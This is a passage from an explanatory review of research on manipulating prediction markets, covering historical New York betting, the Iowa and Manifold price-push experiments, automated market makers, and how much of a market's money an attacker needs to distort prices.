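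The New York betting markets of 1880 to 1944 were far larger than Iowa's. Bettors wagered $158 million (in 2000 dollars) in 1916 alone, and party operatives bet openly. Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers and found 46 charges of foul play. Nineteen accused bettors of pushing the odds, and the rest alleged sham bets or bluffs. In presidential races, the odds returned to near their earlier range within days of an alleged push. When state and city races are included, the odds on Democrats were still above the previous week's range five days after an alleged Democratic attack. Real news may have caused some of these movements. Rhode and Strumpf also note that recovery times shrank from days in New York to hours in Iowa and minutes on TradeSports. But they had at most daily odds for New York, so they could not have seen a recovery that took only hours.

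Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel (2004), in *Manipulation in political stock markets*, reported evidence of manipulation in two markets on the 1999 Berlin state election. Part of the evidence is an email sent to the mailing list for members of the FDP, a small liberal party. Trading in FDP contracts rose afterwards, but so did trading in every other party's contracts, so the email may not have been the cause. Hansen and colleagues were reporting on other people's suspected attempts, but Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, write that Hansen and colleagues "did successfully manipulate" election markets, which makes the study sound like an experiment.

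Rothschild and Sethi (2016) studied a large trader on Intrade during the 2012 presidential election, and Rasooly and Rozzi list the case as an apparent manipulation attempt. On the IEM, the closest thing to a documented attempt by real partisans is the ambiguous buying of Buchanan contracts in 1996.

As Rasooly and Rozzi point out, nobody knows what the price would have done in any of these cases without the suspicious trades. It might have recovered anyway, or stayed down because of real news. Random attacks like those in Iowa avoid this problem, and running many of them would give a more precise answer.

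### The Manifold experiments

Rasooly and Rozzi ran such an experiment on Manifold, a website where users create and bet on yes-or-no questions about topics from elections to the Oscars. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets, each with at least ten traders, to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in one group until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in another until it had fallen by 5 points, and left the third alone. Users bet with Mana, a currency they could not convert to cash but could donate to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar. The researchers excluded markets where moving the price would have cost more than 200 Mana, or about $2.

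The pushes opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the "yes" and "no" groups, and much of it lasted.

| Time after the push | Gap between the groups | Reversion |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The gap combines the effects of upward and downward pushes, so a single push still moved the price by about 2.8 points on average after 60 days. The 95% confidence interval for the 60-day gap is roughly 3 to 8 points. The estimate includes 46 markets that had already settled, where an old bet could no longer affect the price. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points.

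In Iowa, the average effect disappeared within twelve hours, whereas Manifold prices kept three-quarters of their initial change after a week. If Iowa's winner-take-all prices had also kept three-quarters of their initial 2.5-cent change, they would have stayed about 1.9 cents from their starting level. The rough standard error for a day of ordinary news was 0.9 cents, so the observed return to the starting level is about two standard errors from that figure. The difference between the markets is probably real, but eleven attacks in Iowa are too few to be sure.

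Manifold's play currency is an obvious possible explanation for the first results. In late 2024 Manifold introduced markets in Sweepcash, which users could redeem for dollars at about one to one, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them. They moved prices by 4 points instead of 5, because their first results were already circulating and repeated 5-point jumps might have looked suspicious. There were too few suitable markets to leave some untouched as a control group. Moving a price cost $15.72 on average.

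In the Sweepcash markets, the gap between the groups fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, a reversion of 42%. Prices reverted faster than in the main experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the 24 hours before the push, reversion was 51% with Mana and 43% with Sweepcash. Real money therefore does not seem to explain why Iowa prices recovered.

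### Why Manifold prices recovered less

Manifold's markets were much smaller than Iowa's. They had an average of 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bets, while Rhode and Strumpf report about a thousand active investors in Iowa's 2000 presidential markets. Iowa traders also had a steady supply of opinion polls to compare with the price. Many Manifold questions had no comparable outside source, so the market price may have been the best estimate a trader could find.

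The main experiment offers some support for both explanations. The table compares reversion after one week in different kinds of market. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two kinds of market responded alike.

| Markets compared | Reversion | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| More traders / fewer traders | 33% / 17% | 0.056 |
| Question also on Metaculus / not on Metaculus | 47% / 23% | 0.096 |
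| Some trading in the previous 24 hours / none | 51% / 19% | 0.041 |
| Higher total volume / lower total volume | 31% / 19% | 0.191 |

Metaculus, a separate forecasting website, gives traders another probability to consult. Only about 9% of the questions appeared there, which is one reason the comparison is imprecise.

All four differences are in the same direction, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers also did not assign these features at random. A question that attracts many traders probably also gets more news coverage and more trading, so it is hard to say which of these helps prices recover. The markets were also much smaller than Iowa's. Even the quarter with the most traders averaged only 56, and showed a reversion of only 37% after a week. Prices would plausibly recover much more with a thousand traders, but that is an extrapolation.

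Rasooly and Rozzi's theoretical model gives a reason to expect it. On Manifold, people trade with an automated market maker, a program that holds a stock of "yes" and "no" shares and sets the price by formula. In the simplest version, the "yes" price is

number of "no" shares ÷ total number of shares

and the program keeps the product of the two numbers constant. Suppose it holds 1,000 of each, so that the price is 50%. An attacker who spends 105.5 units of currency receives 201 "yes" shares. The program is left with 904.5 "yes" and 1,105.5 "no" shares, and the price is now 55%.

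To bring the price back to 50%, other traders must spend 95.5 units on 201 "no" shares. If the true probability is 50%, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, for an expected profit of 5 units, but there is an even chance of losing all 95.5. A cautious trader will make only part of this bet, and will want a larger expected profit before risking more. Other traders may believe the event has more than a 55% chance, so they have no reason to sell.

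In simulations with eleven traders who each had 100 units and held widely different beliefs, prices recovered only about 40% of the push. With 61 traders, they recovered 82%. The larger group also had more money in total, while the attack cost the same, so each trader took less of the risk. Recovery also rose to 52% when all eleven traders started with the same belief. But when traders adopted the market price as their own belief, prices did not recover at all.

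The incentives on Manifold were also tiny. If the price push in the example were scaled up to cost the full 200 Mana, a trader who reversed it could expect a profit of about 10 Mana, or ten cents for charity.

Iowa's trading system may also have helped. The IEM uses an order book, where people trade with each other at the prices they post. Once an attacker's standing orders have gone, the sale of a single contract at the old price can bring the last traded price back. Manifold uses an automated market maker, so someone has to spend nearly as much as the attacker did to move the price back. This explanation is reasonable, but it is conjecture, because both experiments used the automated market maker throughout and provide no comparison with an order book.

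Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their pushes lasted partly because a 5-point change looked plausible, whereas traders might dismiss a much larger one. The TradeSports attacks fit that idea, since the 44-point drop disappeared faster than the 12.8-point drop. But it cannot explain why prices in Iowa recovered within hours, since the average push there was smaller than on Manifold.

### How much money an attacker needs

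Laboratory experiments let researchers choose how much money a manipulator has and what they want. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders an extra payment that rose with the median transaction price. Everyone knew which way these traders wanted to push the price, and the other traders allowed for it, so the manipulation did not work. The manipulators also bore their own trading losses.

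Deck and colleagues removed that restraint. In their markets, eight traders bought and sold an asset that would be worth either 100 or 0. Each trader received a hint that was right two-thirds of the time. If prices combined the hints correctly, they would track the probability implied by all eight hints. Other participants, the forecasters, watched the trading and bet on the outcome.

In one session, most trading periods also included a manipulator with four times as much money as an ordinary trader, or one-third of all the money in the market. The manipulators knew the true outcome. Their pay depended only on how much the forecasters bet on the wrong result, not on their own trading profits or losses.

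Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the probability implied by the hints was 0.69. In another session without manipulators, where the ordinary traders had more cash, it was 0.59. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02, which made prices useless as a summary of what traders knew. Each of these results comes from a single session with one group of traders, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the contrast with the earlier experiment is large. Deck and colleagues also found that the outstanding bids and asks remained informative when the transaction prices did not, as with Kerry's contract on the IEM in 2004.

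In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study how an attacker's effect on the price grows with the attacker's wealth. Their markets had 100 ordinary traders and one rich trader who always valued the contract 10 points too high. The ordinary traders received new, imperfect information about the true value in every round. With these settings, the rich trader needed about 40% of all the money in the market to distort the price meaningfully.

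The mathematics behind this is simple. Suppose each trader's order is proportional to the trader's money multiplied by the difference between the trader's valuation and the price. If the attacker has a share s of all the money and the other traders are right on average, buying and selling balance when

(1 − s) × (true value − price) + s × (attacker's valuation − price) = 0

Rearranging gives

price error = s × (attacker's valuation − true value)

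An attacker with 40% of the money and a valuation 10 points too high raises the price by 4 points. The error lasts as long as the attacker keeps that valuation and is willing to trade on it.

Smart and colleagues also let the ordinary traders give some weight to the market price when forming their beliefs. A small or moderate weight barely slowed the price's recovery. The price recovered much more slowly, and began to swing up and down, only when traders relied on it completely. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, by contrast, even moderate reliance on the price makes the effects of an attack last longer. The results probably differ because Rasooly and Rozzi's simulated traders receive no new information after the attack, while those of Smart and colleagues receive some in every round. Regular polls could provide such information in an election market.

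According to Smart and colleagues, low limits like Iowa's kept any single trader from becoming large enough to matter. Their formula suggests that this depends on market size as well as the limit. The table shows the formula's results for three moments on the IEM, assuming an extreme attacker who values a contract 50 cents too high. The calculation uses the value of all unit portfolios as the other traders' money.

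| Market | Other traders' money | Error from one $500 account | Error from ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all, 20 July 2000 | $8,544 | 3¢ | 18¢ |
| Winner-take-all, 4 November 2000 | $71,521 | 0.3¢ | 3¢ |
| Control of Congress, 31 January 2026 | $1,297 | 14¢ | 40¢ |

These figures are rough and probably too high, because traders also keep cash in their accounts that they could use against an attacker. The formula also assumes a contract with two outcomes, while the 2026 market has five. But the differences between the rows are large. In the last days of the 2000 campaign, one $500 account could hardly have produced a lasting error, whereas in a quiet market it would hold more than a quarter of all the money.

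Ten accounts would need ten people willing to lose money for a shared cause. Deck and colleagues point out that the manipulators in earlier laboratory studies all gained from a false price, so each had a reason to leave the expensive trading to the others. A group of partisans on the IEM would have the same problem unless someone else covered their losses.
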